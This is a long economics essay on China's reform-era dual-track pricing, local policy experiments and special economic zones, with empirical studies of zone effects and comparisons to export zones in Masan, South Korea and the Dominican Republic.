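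Freeing all prices at once leads to the same output of 150 units but takes 500 yuan from the planned buyers, who have every reason to oppose it. The algebra shows why output is the same. Let Q be the quota, p the plan price, m the market price, q the factory's output and C(q) its cost. Then

profit = pQ + m(q − Q) − C(q)

The factory decides whether to make one more unit by comparing the cost of that unit with m. The quota only transfers (m − p)Q, here 500 yuan, from the factory to its old customers. Economists call such a transfer inframarginal because it doesn't affect the decision about the last unit.

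Resale can then correct the plan's mistakes. A planned buyer who values a unit at 12 yuan can sell it for 15 to someone who needs it more. A factory whose costs are 18 yuan per unit can meet its quota by buying units on the market at 15.

The argument holds only if the quota stays fixed and the state enforces deliveries. If the quota can rise, the factory will expect every extra unit this year to become an obligation next year. Enforcement is needed because a factory that can sell quota goods at 15 will not willingly hand them over at 10. Qian points out that the state needs its strength here to protect the people who could have lost, whereas a strong state is usually pictured forcing through a painful reform.

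China's figures fit the first condition fairly well. State purchases of grain rose from 47.8 million tonnes in 1978 to 50.5 million in 1988, while the harvest grew from 305 million to 394 million. The plan's share of steel fell from 52 per cent in 1981 to 30 per cent in 1990. Planned coal deliveries rose by 98 million tonnes between 1981 and 1989, mainly because the state opened new mines, but coal sold on the market rose by 335 million.

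Enforcement was the weaker condition. In *Chinese Transition Paths*, Bramall objects that the two prices made a class of people rich who bought from the state at the low price and sold at the high one, and he traces much of China's present inequality of wealth to this. If a planned buyer resells its own allocation, the theorem still holds, since that buyer is better off and nobody is worse off than before. If an official diverts the goods from a factory that needed them, the factory loses and the theorem fails. The theorem also doesn't cover who ends up with the gains, which was a large part of Bramall's complaint.

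The labour rules of 1986 followed the same logic, but protected job security instead of access to cheap steel. Existing workers kept their security, and only new recruits got the new terms. A zone also divides people between old and new rules, but by place instead of by date or quantity. In each case the reformers let the people with the most to lose stay under the old rules, which is easier in the short run but leaves two systems to merge later.

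### Why officials wanted trials

Local officials took risks on these experiments partly because success could advance their careers. Shenzhen's first leaders often acted before they had permission. O'Donnell and colleagues describe how powerful patrons in Beijing protected these leaders and approved their actions afterwards, and how that protection ended when the leaders became a liability. Luo Zhengqi, the first president of Shenzhen University, joked that the border of what was allowed could snap back like a rubber band and leave a reformer alone outside it.

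*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policies through 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020. It found that local governments originated about 80 per cent of new policy ideas, and that Beijing adopted nearly a quarter of those. Before 2013, an official one standard deviation more innovative than average had about 8 per cent better promotion prospects.

Competition for promotion also discouraged copying, since cities whose leaders were close rivals tended not to borrow from each other. When an official who had created a policy moved on, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40 per cent, which suggests that the official had been promoting it for personal credit. After 2013 officials were no longer rewarded for innovation but for carrying out Beijing's orders quickly and completely. The incentives that helped Shenzhen's rules spread in the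 1980s were therefore not permanent.

### What Beijing could learn from its trials

In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments that central ministries launched between 1980 and 2020. These usually took place in "experimentation points", cities or counties that tried a policy before Beijing decided whether to adopt it nationwide. The experiments lasted a little over two years on average, and 46 per cent of the policies never became national. Beijing rarely cancelled a failed policy openly and usually just stopped expanding it.

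In 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the trial sites had higher output per head than other places in the year before the trial began. In half of all the experiments, the difference between trial sites and other places was large enough to reject representative selection at the 10 per cent significance level. This went against Beijing's own guidance, which called for representative sites.

Nearly half of the bias came from personal incentives. Local politicians who still had time and room to be promoted were keener to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had political ties. During a trial, local governments spent almost 5 per cent more on the relevant policy area, but they did not do so when the same policy went national. Trials therefore often tested policies in rich places with ambitious leaders and larger budgets.

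Beijing did not fully correct for favorable conditions in trial cities. A policy was more likely to be adopted nationally if its trial city happened to receive a windfall from land sales, even though the windfall had no bearing on the policy's merits. After the rollout, places that resembled the trial sites gained substantially more than others. The published version of *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang 2025, *Journal of Political Economy*) reaches the same broad conclusions.

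Two limits of the study matter for Shenzhen. Ministries launched fewer than ten experiments a year in the 1980s and 1990s, so most of the sample is from after that. The documents also leave out local ideas that failed before any ministry noticed them, so the true failure rate of local reform was higher than 46 per cent.

Still, Shenzhen has the problem in an extreme form. By output per head it was already richer than the average Chinese county in 1980, and no other county adjoined Hong Kong. It also tried many policies at once, and Wang and Yang note that experimental zones such as Shenzhen and Pudong were not meant to isolate the effect of any single one. Shenzhen's boom could show that China could combine foreign factories, land leases and contract labour without political collapse, but not which of these had caused the growth or whether the package would work far inland.

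### Villages against zones

In a rival account, the zones played a minor part in China's rise. Its best-known advocate, the economist Yasheng Huang, credits rural reform and rural entrepreneurs with the growth of the 1980s. Qian reaches a similar view of the zones through a different argument, and his figures are convincing.

Foreign investment in China was tiny in the 1980s, and even at its peak in the 1990s it supplied only about 10 per cent of total investment. Inland provinces with little foreign money or trade also grew fast. If Chinese provinces were counted as separate economies, they would make up about 20 of the 30 fastest-growing in the world over the 1980s and 1990s. Russia opened its economy further than China did but did not get similar growth or investment.

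Most of the new industry belonged to township and village enterprises, rural firms that local governments controlled. In 1993 these enterprises employed 52 million people, more than 25 times the population of Shenzhen in 1990. All local government firms, urban and rural, produced 42 per cent of China's industrial output that year, while private firms produced less than 15 per cent. Huang gives private owners a larger role, and the two accounts differ over how many township firms were private in practice.

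These firms did not need a zone's legal privileges because township governments owned and protected them. China had no courts that could reliably defend private property, and political campaigns hit private business in 1983, 1987 and 1989. A township government was a safer owner because Beijing relied on it to keep order and build roads. It also had reason to help its factories, since their profits paid for local services. In 1985 these firms reinvested 46 per cent of their after-tax profits, and another 49 per cent went to local public spending.

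Rural reform reached Shenzhen before the zone was established. According to O'Donnell and colleagues, when the first officials and engineers arrived in 1979, household farming contracts had already spread through the county's 21 communes, and farmers were selling their surplus in Guangdong and Hong Kong.

The rural account explains growth in the 1980s better, because Shenzhen was too small and its rules had barely spread beyond the coast. The zones have a stronger claim to the growth that followed. By the late 1990s foreign investment was substantial, and private firms were replacing township firms as the main source of growth. Those private firms hired on contracts and leased land under rules tried earlier in Shenzhen. The zones still share the credit, since Shanghai tried labour contracts in the same year as Shenzhen and township firms had already trained millions of farmers in factory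 work. Like the zones' rules, household farming began as a local experiment that Beijing permitted and then copied, but it did not need a fenced-off zone.

### What Beijing did not copy

The central government copied only what it found useful from Shenzhen. Shekou, the industrial park under Yuan Geng, held contested elections for its management committee every two years from 1983, with a vote of confidence each year. The number of voters rose from about 300 in 1983 to more than 2,000 in 1986, when turnout was 84 per cent. Hu Yaobang, the party's general secretary, supported the experiment, and in 1986 the premier, Zhao Ziyang, said that Shenzhen could go a step ahead of the country in political reform. Hu fell from power in January 1987, the party kept its monopoly on power, and the elections never became a national model.

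Shenzhen had no local legislature until 1990. Gu Mu had wanted to give its mayor something like a colonial governor's powers, so that the zone could act quickly before it had its own laws. Several leaders in Beijing preferred to delay a legislature because the centre was directing zone policy and an elected body might interfere. In June 1987 Deng made a broader argument for quick decisions, telling Yugoslav visitors that the decision to create the zones had taken effect at once because the system did not allow endless debate. Shenzhen's freedom to experiment depended on concentrated power, and the people who held that power also decided which experiments would survive.

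The land reform was also incomplete. Qiao argues in *The Politics of Chinese Land* that the government reformed urban land first, in 1988, because it expected much less resistance in the cities, and left rural land for later. Three decades of reform succeeded in the cities but failed in the countryside, where villagers still could not sell land on the same terms. City governments became a new group with an interest in keeping this difference, because they could take farmland at low cost and lease it to developers at the market price, much as people who got steel at the low planned price had once resold it.

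## China's other zones: what the same privileges did elsewhere

In 1980 Beijing gave Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen much the same privileges as Shenzhen. In 1988 it extended them to Hainan, an island off the south coast that became a province that year. None of the four has come close to Shenzhen's size. Shantou fell behind most sharply, having started in 1980 with four times Shenzhen's output and more than twenty times its exports. Economists have since used data on hundreds of smaller Chinese zones to measure how much such privileges usually add to a local economy and whether nearby places gain or lose.

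### Same rules, different neighbours

Investors preferred Shenzhen from the start. In 1981, by Zeng's figures, it received about half of China's foreign direct investment, while Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen together received less than a tenth.

Location best explains the difference between the zones. Zhuhai adjoins Macao, whose economy was far smaller than Hong Kong's. Beijing chose Shantou and Xiamen largely because many emigrants came from there. Xiamen also faces Taiwan, but Taiwan's government did not allow its firms to invest on the mainland when the zone opened. A Hong Kong factory owner could drive to Shenzhen, sort out a production problem and be home the same evening, and could leave design, finance and shipping in Hong Kong. An emigrant in Bangkok might pay for a factory in his home town, but he could not visit it so easily.

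Closeness to Hong Kong fits the cases better than local politics does, though five zones are too few to be sure. Local politics may also have mattered, since Shantou had an established administration and Shenzhen did not. But Zhuhai was a rural border county much like Shenzhen, its officials had similar freedom, and it still attracted far less money.

Hainan had more land than the other four zones combined, and in the early 1990s much of the money invested there went into a property bubble. By then leaseholders could resell land rights, and a buyer who expects prices to rise has little reason to build. Shenzhen had also overbuilt, in the mid-1980s, but orders from Hong Kong firms for its factories ended the slump. Hainan had no such customers nearby. Its strengths are tropical crops, fish farming and tourism.

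### Estimating what a zone adds

China created hundreds of zones after 1984. Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, count 1,572 founded by 2008, all but 70 of them in 1992 or later.

| Period | New zones | Approved by Beijing | Approved by provinces | Share on the coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–83 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1984–91 | 66 | 46 | 20 | 65% |
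| 1992–99 | 559 | 93 | 466 | 60% |
| 2000–04 | 261 | 64 | 197 | 44% |
| 2005–08 | 682 | 19 | 663 | 50% |

Most of China's other zones were "development zones" covering part of a city or county. Foreign, exporting and high-technology firms in them paid 15 to 24 per cent tax on profits instead of the normal 33 per cent. They also imported machinery for export production duty-free and paid less for land. In Guizhou, a poor inland province, a certified high-technology firm might pay only 25 to 35 per cent of the usual land fee. Each zone had its own committee to approve projects and manage land, and the zone's success counted towards local officials' careers.

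Nobody can observe how a place with a zone would have done without one. Economists instead estimate the zone's effect by comparing the place's growth with that of similar places without zones, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the factories in one town produced 100 million yuan of goods before the town got a zone and 180 million afterwards, while output in a similar town without a zone rose from 100 million to 130 million. Researchers would attribute 30 million of the first town's growth to the general boom and the other 50 million to the zone.

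The method gives the wrong answer if the zone town was about to boom anyway. This is the main threat to studies of Chinese zones, because the central government deliberately chose places with good locations, existing industry and skilled workers. Cities that got zones early already had better roads, ports, airports, telephone networks and banks than those that got them later, according to Jin Wang (2019), in *Do Place-Based Policies Work?*

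The method also goes wrong if the zone affects the comparison town. Suppose that without any zone both towns would have reached 140 million, but a factory producing 10 million moved from the second town into the zone. The researcher still measures a gain of 50 million, but the two towns together produce 310 million instead of 280 million, a gain of only 30 million.

### Inside the boundary

Lu, Wang and Zhu dealt with both problems by looking at very small areas. They used two censuses covering every manufacturing firm in China, from the end of 2004 and 2008, to study the 663 provincial zones created in 2006. They matched firms' addresses to lists of the villages in each zone, then compared 3,963 zone villages with 55,986 other villages in the same counties.

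They then repeated the comparison using only firms within a kilometre of a zone's edge, where the land and roads on either side should be similar. They also compared counties that had a new zone with counties that did not. The table gives the extra growth they attribute to the zones.

| Extra growth, per cent | Zone villages | Within 1 km of the edge | Whole counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 58 | 63 | 13 |
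| Employment | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| Output | 49 | 60 | 17 |
| Number of firms | 29 | 27 | 12 |
| Productivity | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Wages | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

The paper reads these percentages directly from the estimates of a logarithmic model, and this method understates large increases. An estimate of 0.58 corresponds to a rise of 78 per cent, and the 49 per cent reported for output corresponds to a rise of 64 per cent.

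Almost all the extra output came from more machines and workers. Productivity, the output firms get from a given amount of both, rose by only 1.5 per cent. Nearly all of the gain also came from firms opening and closing, while existing firms changed little. Industries that use a lot of capital gained most, as one would expect from a programme that mainly makes capital and land cheaper. Zones with better access to markets did not do significantly better than others.

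The evidence that the chosen villages were not already pulling ahead is fairly good. Zone villages and other villages were on similar paths in 2005, and county records, which go back to 1998, show no clear lead before 2006. The size of the effect is less certain. Without adjustment for the villages' characteristics in 2004, the estimated gain in capital drops from 58 to 33 per cent and the gain in output from 49 to 33 per cent. The paper calls the unadjusted estimates slightly smaller, which understates the difference. Both sets of estimates are still large, so there is little doubt that factories gathered in the new zones.

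This is the opposite of what happened at Shenzhen's fence, where firms clustered just outside. The provincial zones of 2006 probably differed because they offered cheaper land and lower taxes without restricting who could work there.

Lu and colleagues also roughly estimated the programme's net benefit for 2006 to 2008 at $15.62 billion, or about $24 million per zone. They subtracted $6.98 billion of forgone tax from gains of $22.60 billion to firms, workers and landlords. They did not subtract the cost of roads and power lines, or the losses of farmers whose land city governments had bought below the market price. If infrastructure cost more than $24 million in a typical zone, the programme had not paid for itself by 2008, though the roads would remain useful after that.

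In a 2016 study, the economists Simon Alder, Lin Shao and Fabrizio Zilibotti followed 276 Chinese cities from 1988 to 2010, comparing cities before and after they got a zone with cities that had none. A zone approved by Beijing raised a city's output by about 20 per cent in the long run. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, when China as a whole was growing by more than 9 per cent. This is a good result for a change in local rules, but it is far smaller than Shenzhen's growth.

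They found no significant effect from provincial zones, which Lu and colleagues found so effective. Dilution probably explains part of the difference. A provincial zone that raises a village's factory output by half raises its county's by 17 per cent. A Chinese city usually contains several counties and much economic activity besides factories, so a large effect in a village can be too small to detect in figures for the whole city.

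### Wages and the cost of living

A zone can raise wages without making workers better off if rents and prices nearby rise just as fast, because the gain then goes to landlords and shopkeepers. In *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013), Jin Wang therefore compared wages with living costs in Chinese cities. She looked at cities that got zones early and cities that got them later, using the later cities, before they got their zones, to estimate how the early cities would have fared without one. The later cities are a reasonable stand-in because they too were eventually considered suitable for a zone.

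She found that wages rose by more than the local cost of living. Zones also raised foreign investment per head by 112 per cent on average and did not crowd out domestic investment. Cities with several zones gained more than cities with one.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. An earlier version of the work, her 2010 doctoral thesis, *Essays on incentives and Chinese economic reform*, also found increases, but smaller ones. It put the rise in foreign investment per head at 58 per cent, about half the later figure, and the rise in yearly productivity growth at 0.6 percentage points, against 1.6 in the later work.

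Studies of zones created at different times also face a statistical problem that economists worked out only around 2020. The standard calculation partly compares places that are just getting a zone with places that already have one. If growth is still speeding up in the early zones, the result can be badly wrong. Jin Wang's study predates the corrections for this problem.

Zones also affected local schooling. Using thirty years of Chinese data, Lu, Sun and Wu found in *Special Economic Zones and Human Capital Investment* that zones raised high school enrolment overall. Technology zones encouraged teenagers to stay in school because jobs there pay high school graduates more. Export zones discouraged them because factories there hire people who left after middle school. A city that wants better-educated workers in the future may therefore do better with a zone that hires few teenagers.

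### Gains and losses for the neighbours

The studies disagree about how zones affected places just outside them. Jin Wang found that zones in adjacent cities cut a city's foreign investment per head by 33 per cent. Alder, Shao and Zilibotti found that a Beijing-approved zone raised output in nearby cities, an effect that grew over the first ten years. Lu and colleagues found small positive effects on nearby villages and very little effect beyond 20 kilometres.

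The 2016 study measured total output, including services and farming, while Lu and colleagues counted only manufacturing firms. A foreign company that wants one factory in the region will build it in the city with the zone, so the city next door loses foreign investment. But that neighbour may still sell the factory boxes, house its workers or copy its methods, so its total output can rise.

Time and distance also matter. Suppliers take years to appear, and Lu and colleagues studied only the first two years after the zones opened. A neighbouring city may be 100 kilometres away, much farther than the villages they studied. The kind of zone may matter more than time or distance, because Alder, Shao and Zilibotti found positive effects on neighbours only around zones approved by Beijing. Both studies found that provincial zones had little effect on surrounding areas.

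Even the small effects in the village study are uncertain, because two tests gave different results. One compared villages without a zone in counties that had a zone elsewhere with villages in counties that had none. Output in the first group grew by an extra 12 per cent, employment by 7 per cent and the number of firms by 5 per cent. The other test grouped villages by distance from the nearest zone, in rings two kilometres wide. It found almost no effect on output, employment or the number of firms, and small effects on productivity and wages, of which only the productivity effect was statistically significant.

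The difference between 12 per cent and nothing matters because the same counties had about 14 other villages for every zone village, so a 12 per cent gain across all of them could be worth as much as the gain inside the zones. But the first test could not separate the zone's influence from other causes of county-wide growth, such as a new highway. The ring test is more reliable because it compared villages within the same county. On that evidence, the neighbours neither gained nor lost much in the first two years.

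*Difference-in-Differences under Local Dependence on Networks* (Sato and Sugasawa, 2026) applies a new method to zone villages in 2004 and 2008. Older methods require researchers to assume in advance how neighbours matter, for example that only the number of nearby zones counts. The new method records which of a village's closest neighbours got a zone and estimates from the data how they matter. It also estimates how much a zone in one village changes output in the others, which is closer to what a government needs to know.

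They found that zone villages had negative effects on one another and almost none on villages outside. This fits the idea that similar zones compete for the same investors, but it is only weak evidence because they define "neighbours" by similarity rather than distance. Their two estimates of a zone's effect on its own village, 0.23 and 0.03, are also far apart.

Studies of larger parks have found more positive results. Lu and colleagues cite a study led by Siqi Zheng of 110 industrial parks in eight big cities, which found that plants inside the parks became 25.7 per cent more productive. The parks added to their cities' economies rather than just moving activity around, and surrounding districts benefited more than in the village study. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, says in its summary of Zheng's study that the benefits were local and varied a good deal from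 park to park.

Jin Wang's figure for lost foreign investment also helps explain why China ended up with so many zones. A city without one was losing a third of its foreign investment to neighbours that had one. It could win that investment back by opening its own zone, but the new zone drew investment away from the next city, which then had the same reason to apply. If every city in a region has a zone, each still gains foreign investment, but by simple subtraction the gain falls from 112 per cent to about 79, and every city gives up tax revenue.

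### Promising places went first

Jin Wang found that zones opened later raised wages less than the early ones and diverted more investment from elsewhere. She attributes this to investors having hundreds of zones to choose from, which makes a new one easy to replace. A tax rate of 15 per cent made a city stand out in 1985, but by 2006 dozens of places in the same province could offer something like it.

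She also thinks that Chinese zones did well because the rest of the country had weak property rights and poor infrastructure, and because workers and capital could not move easily. A zone with secure leases and reliable power gave firms something they could not get outside it. In the United States and Europe, where firms can get these things almost anywhere, a zone is more likely to move businesses than to create them. If she is right, a zone's effect should shrink as the host economy improves, which is one way a zone can be absorbed.

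The other explanation is selection. Beijing gave zones to the most promising cities first, so the early zones may look effective partly because their cities would have grown anyway. In *Essays in International Economics*, Yasheng Zhang (2024) tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that made Beijing more likely to put a zone in a place but had no other effect on the place's growth.

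Zhang used the distance between the dialects spoken in each mainland county and those that Hong Kong residents reported in the 1961 census to predict which areas got zones. In the late 1970s most foreign investors were Hong Kong businesspeople, many from families that had left the mainland, and they liked to invest near their ancestral home towns. Planners who wanted their money had reason to put zones in such places. The emigration had happened long before the reforms and had little to do with which towns would prosper in the 1980s.

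Even among places equally far from Hong Kong, those with dialects closer to Hong Kong's were more likely to get a zone. In data from the 2000s, the zones raised both total output and output per head, and the effect grew over time, though it was statistically significant only in some years. The effect on total output was smaller than ordinary comparisons suggest, as one would expect if promising places got zones first, but the effect on output per head was larger. Zhang found that the gains came mainly from investment and productivity rather than a mass arrival of workers, so the typical zone did not grow the way Shenzhen did.

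If Hong Kong people preferred to invest near their ancestral homes, as the method assumes, a dialect tie would have brought money to a town with or without a zone, and the calculation would count that money as an effect of the zone. Zhang shows that provinces with closer ties were not doing better before the reforms. This makes it less likely that history or geography explains the result, but it doesn't rule out this bias, because Hong Kong investors could hardly invest on the mainland before the reforms.

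Zhoushan, a group of islands near Shanghai, fits the pattern of weaker effects in places that are already well off. Beijing made it a "national new area", a newer kind of large zone. *How Does the National New Area Impact the Local Economy?* (2024) compares Zhoushan's actual growth with an estimate of how it would have grown without that status. For the first four years, Zhoushan used its resources more efficiently but grew more slowly than expected. Both effects then faded. The paper concludes that new areas do more for growth in less developed places, which is reasonable, though it rests on one city and a handful of other studies.

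The International Growth Centre cites 2007 estimates by World Bank researchers that China's industrial parks, a category that largely overlaps with the zones, produced about 22 per cent of national output and 60 per cent of exports, received 46 per cent of foreign investment and had created more than 30 million jobs. Shenzhen's share of national output was then about 2.5 per cent. China's zones reached a fifth of the economy because governments kept opening new ones, often where industry was already growing. Much of that output would have existed without them.

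## Masan, the Dominican Republic and Mexico: export zones with and without local suppliers

Shenzhen influenced the rest of China mainly through rules that Beijing copied. An ordinary export processing zone offers less to copy, so its effect depends more on whether local firms come to supply it. South Korea, the Dominican Republic and Mexico all began letting foreign factories import materials duty-free to make goods for export between 1965 and 1970, but local firms went on to supply far more in some places than in others. The sociologist Andrew Schrank argued in *Export Processing Zones* (2001) that the difference came from the state of each country's own industry outside the zones.

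### Masan and its Korean suppliers

In 1969 income per head was almost the same in South Korea ($518) and the Dominican Republic ($519), according to Schrank's figures. South Korea's law on export zones took effect on 1 January 1970, and its first zone opened within about a year at Masan, a port on the south coast. Officials expected it to take in industries that were becoming too expensive to run in Japan.

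Masan had 1,200 workers in 1971 and 33,900 at its peak in 1984, more than three-quarters of them women, according to the United Nations Industrial Development Organization's *Export Processing Zones in Transition* (1988). In 1985 electronics and electrical goods made up 64 per cent of the zone's exports and precision machinery another 14 per cent.

At first the factories imported almost all their materials and parts, but within four years they were buying a quarter of them in Korea. However, the official figures count purchases from other firms in the zone as Korean, and these purchases became very large. The last column below excludes them, using UNIDO's data on sales between zone firms.

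| Year | Materials from all Korean sources, per cent | From Korean firms outside the zone, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1975 | 24.4 | about 20 |
| 1977 | 33.4 | about 26 |
| 1978 | 31.1 | about 12 |
| 1982 | 35.8 | under 10 |
| 1985 | 32.3 | 12.9 |

The first column of percentages rises and then levels off at about a third. In the second, purchases from the rest of Korea peak in the late 1970s and then fall by more than half. Purchases from other zone firms doubled in 1978 alone, and UNIDO thought that one or more Korean suppliers might have moved into the zone. If so, they kept selling to the exporters, but their jobs were now inside the zone.

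Even 12.9 per cent was high for an export zone. The comparable share was 2.9 per cent in Malaysia's zones in the early 1980s and 4.1 per cent or less in two zones in the Philippines. Masan's share also varied by product. In 1985 its shoe factories got 77 per cent of their materials from Korean sources, while its precision machinery makers got 16 per cent.

Zone firms also subcontracted work to firms outside the zone. Orders were growing faster than zone firms could fill them, so in 1973 the government changed the law to let them subcontract up to 30 per cent of the production process, measured by cost. It later raised the limit to 60 per cent. By 1985, 193 outside firms were doing this work, most with fewer than 50 employees. They employed about 7,500 people on zone orders, one for every four workers inside the zone.

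### How much the Korean government did

Some scholars have described Masan as an enclave and others as a model of local supply. O'Flaherty (2008), in *Understanding Dynamic Linkages and Technology Spillover from Korea's Masan Free Export Zone*, a master's thesis that used the zone administration's archives, argues that Masan's ties to Korean firms were strong and mostly the result of policy. The disagreement is probably partly about which purchases to count as local, since the 1985 figure is 32 per cent by one definition and 13 per cent by the other.

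The government's most important measure was to treat suppliers like exporters. According to Willmore's *Export Processing in the Caribbean* (1996), a study for the UN's economic commission for the region, customs officials encouraged Korean firms to sell to the zone and let them buy imported materials at duty-free prices. This removed the disadvantage local suppliers usually face when competing with duty-free imports.

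Cheap credit also helped. Exporters could borrow against a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay for an order. Until July 1986, a manufacturer with a $100,000 letter could borrow about $92,000 to buy Korean materials but only $64,000 for imported ones. These terms applied to all Korean manufacturers, in or out of the zone.

Officials also made clear that they wanted zone firms to buy Korean goods, though they never ordered it. None of the managers UNIDO's researchers interviewed in late 1986 reported any pressure. They bought locally when price and quality were right. A few had accepted slightly worse Korean parts, which raised their rejection rates, and the researchers had the impression that these managers were helping their suppliers improve. Because the managers had agreed to be interviewed, they may have been on better terms with the government than most.

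UNIDO concluded that the growing competitiveness of Korean industry mattered most. This is compatible with O'Flaherty's emphasis on policy, because the state had spent two decades protecting, lending to and pushing Korean manufacturers, and by the late 1970s some of them made parts that a Japanese electronics firm would buy.

### Why Masan lost importance

Masan and a smaller zone at Iri, which opened in 1974, together never had more than 1.2 per cent of Korea's manufacturing jobs. In 1974 Masan's workers earned more than the average Korean factory worker, $869 a year against $749. By 1985 they earned less, $2,746 against $3,635. Korean industry had moved into work that paid better, while the zone still did mostly simple assembly. Its value added per worker in 1982 was under a third of the national average.

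By 1983 the tax holidays of 68 firms in the zone had also expired. That year a trade ministry official wrote that several foreign investors wanted to sell their businesses and take their money home.

The Masan zone supplied over 26 per cent of its province's exports at its peak and about 20 per cent until 2003, but its share later dropped to around 2 per cent, according to Asia Economy's *Changwon Special City Lays the Foundation for Masan's New 50-Year Future*. In 2020 it had 5,400 workers, less than a sixth of the 1984 number, and exported $785 million, Hwang Choi reported in *Rep. Choi Hyung-doo of the United Future Party, Masan Free Trade Zone*. It had exported $698 million in 1985, when a dollar was worth far more.

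Masan is still one of 13 free trade zones listed in Invest Korea's *Industrial Sites* (2025), and Korean goods entering these zones still qualify for Invest Korea's tariff exemptions or refunds. But Masan was absorbed in that the country around it became richer and more industrial than the zone, and firms no longer needed to be there to export from Korea.

### The Dominican Republic: many jobs, few suppliers

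The first Dominican zone was private. Gulf and Western, an American conglomerate, bought a sugar plantation and the country's largest mill at La Romana in 1968. A year later it opened an industrial zone nearby, partly so that the wives and families of its sugar workers could earn wages, which it hoped would soften the workers' own pay demands. According to Farole and Akinci's volume, the company lobbied for tax incentives and moved in some of its American subsidiaries to get the zone started.

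Growth was slow until the mid-1980s, when the United States gave Caribbean countries duty-free access for about 3,000 products and the Dominican government devalued the peso. In 1987 Dominican export workers cost $0.79 an hour, compared with $13.66 for similar workers in the United States. Zone employment rose from 36,000 in 1985 to nearly 100,000 in 1989 and peaked at about 195,000 in the early 2000s.

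This made the zones far more important to the Dominican Republic than Masan was to Korea. In 1992 they supplied 63 per cent of the country's manufacturing jobs, more than two-thirds of them in clothing and textiles. Yet an American aid study of 1989 found that the country's 200 export manufacturers bought "almost nothing from the local economy". Schrank, citing the official free zones council, writes that zone firms got no more than 0.01 per cent of their materials locally. But the council's figures for 1997, $2,439 million of imported goods and about $13 million of local purchases, imply roughly 0.5 per cent.

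### Why local factories could not sell a cardboard box

Zone factories need huge numbers of cardboard boxes, which are bulky and expensive to ship. In the early 1990s the Dominican Republic had seven box factories outside the zones, but Willmore found that none sold regularly to a zone firm. They got orders only when a shipment from abroad was late.

Two rules kept local suppliers out. Until January 1993, any business that wanted to sell to a zone firm first had to register as an exporter, which required many forms and left much to officials' discretion. The government also did not refund the duty suppliers had paid on imported materials. A 1979 law on temporary imports should have solved the duty problem but never worked well.

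Suppose the paper for a box costs 60 cents on the world market, making the box costs 25 cents and shipping a finished box from abroad costs 10 cents. A foreign box then reaches the zone for 95 cents. If the local factory pays 30 per cent duty on its paper, its box costs 103 cents and it loses the order to a factory overseas. If the government refunds the duty, its box costs 85 cents and it wins the order.

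A Korean who ran a garment factory in one of the zones left his job to open a box factory inside the zone, where he could bring in paper duty-free. He later sold it and began building a second one in another zone. Duty-free inputs thus gave suppliers a reason to move into the zones instead of selling to them from outside. Suppliers may also have moved into the zone at Masan.

Saint Lucia, an island of about 140,000 people, by contrast required no export licence from suppliers and charged them only 3 per cent customs on imported materials. All but one of the island's export plants bought their boxes from a local company, whose main business was banana cartons.

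American tariff rules also discouraged local supply, as they did in Mexico. When a garment was sewn abroad from cloth cut in America, the United States charged duty only on the value added abroad and gave the garment a generous import quota. Almost all Dominican clothing exports entered this way. Even a good Dominican weaver with duty-free yarn would have found few customers, because the factories got the lower duties and generous quotas by using American cloth.

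A US aid programme of the late 1980s and early 1990s provides the strongest evidence that the rules were only part of the problem. Its organisers hoped to turn 40 Dominican manufacturers into zone suppliers with $80 million of sales, but when the programme ended in 1993 they had 12 suppliers and $4 million of sales. The zones had plenty of demand for textiles, precision plastic parts and metal stamping, but often no Dominican firm made them well enough, or at all. Other manufacturers earned comfortable profits behind tariffs and did not want the risk of supplying the zones. The few firms that succeeded made things such as cardboard boxes and rubber bands.

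These manufacturers were a shielded sector, meaning that the law protected them from competition with more productive firms. The zones had to export, so they did not threaten these manufacturers. This requirement made the zones politically easy to create, but it also left Dominican factories with little reason to improve.

### From shirts to medical devices

For decades the United States had set quotas on clothing imports from each country under an international agreement, the Multi-Fibre Arrangement. The quotas held back the cheapest Asian producers, which left room for Dominican ones. When the system ended in 2005, Dominican factories, which had been losing orders to Central America since 2001, had to compete with China directly. The country's share of the American clothing market fell from about 5 per cent to 2.

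Employment in the Dominican zones had dropped to 134,426 by 2010, 31 per cent below its peak, according to *Special Economic Zones in the Dominican Republic*, a World Bank study (Ferrantino, Riaño and colleagues, 2016). Grupo M, the Caribbean's largest clothing maker, had employed up to 14,000 people. It cut its Dominican workforce to 4,000 and employed another 4,000 in a zone it built in Haiti, where wages were lower.

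The zones recovered by changing products. Medical equipment, medicines and footwear more than doubled their share of zone exports between 2005 and 2015, while clothing's share fell to 23 per cent. The new industries pay better but employ fewer people for the same output. This hurt women in particular, because they had held most of the sewing jobs.

The change did little for local suppliers. In a census of zone firms that the central bank published in 2014, 81 per cent of materials came from abroad, 12 per cent from other zone firms and 7 per cent from Dominican firms outside the zones. The 7 per cent is well above 0.5 per cent, but the two figures come from different kinds of survey. Clothing firms got 28 per cent of their inputs within the country, including the zones, while makers of medical and electrical equipment got less than 3 per cent. If medical devices keep growing, local purchasing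 could fall even while the zones do well.

The Dominican government loosened the rules separating the zones from the rest of the economy, mainly because the World Trade Organization prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting. A 1990 law had required zone firms to export at least 80 per cent of their output. Law 56-07, passed in 2007, lifted this requirement for textiles, leather and footwear and gave firms in those industries outside the zones duty-free access to 126 kinds of input. In 2011 another law lifted the export requirement for every industry.

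Few zone firms started selling in the domestic market. Many clothing and shoe companies that the World Bank team interviewed did not know that the export requirement had ended, and others thought the customs paperwork was not worth it for such a small market. The zones still attracted firms because they kept their tax breaks and no longer required firms to export. After the 2007 law, the proportion of exporters located in zones rose by 7 percentage points more in the favoured industries than in the others. Firms outside the zones had supplied 1.5 per cent of the favoured industries' exports, and their share rose only to 2.5 per cent.

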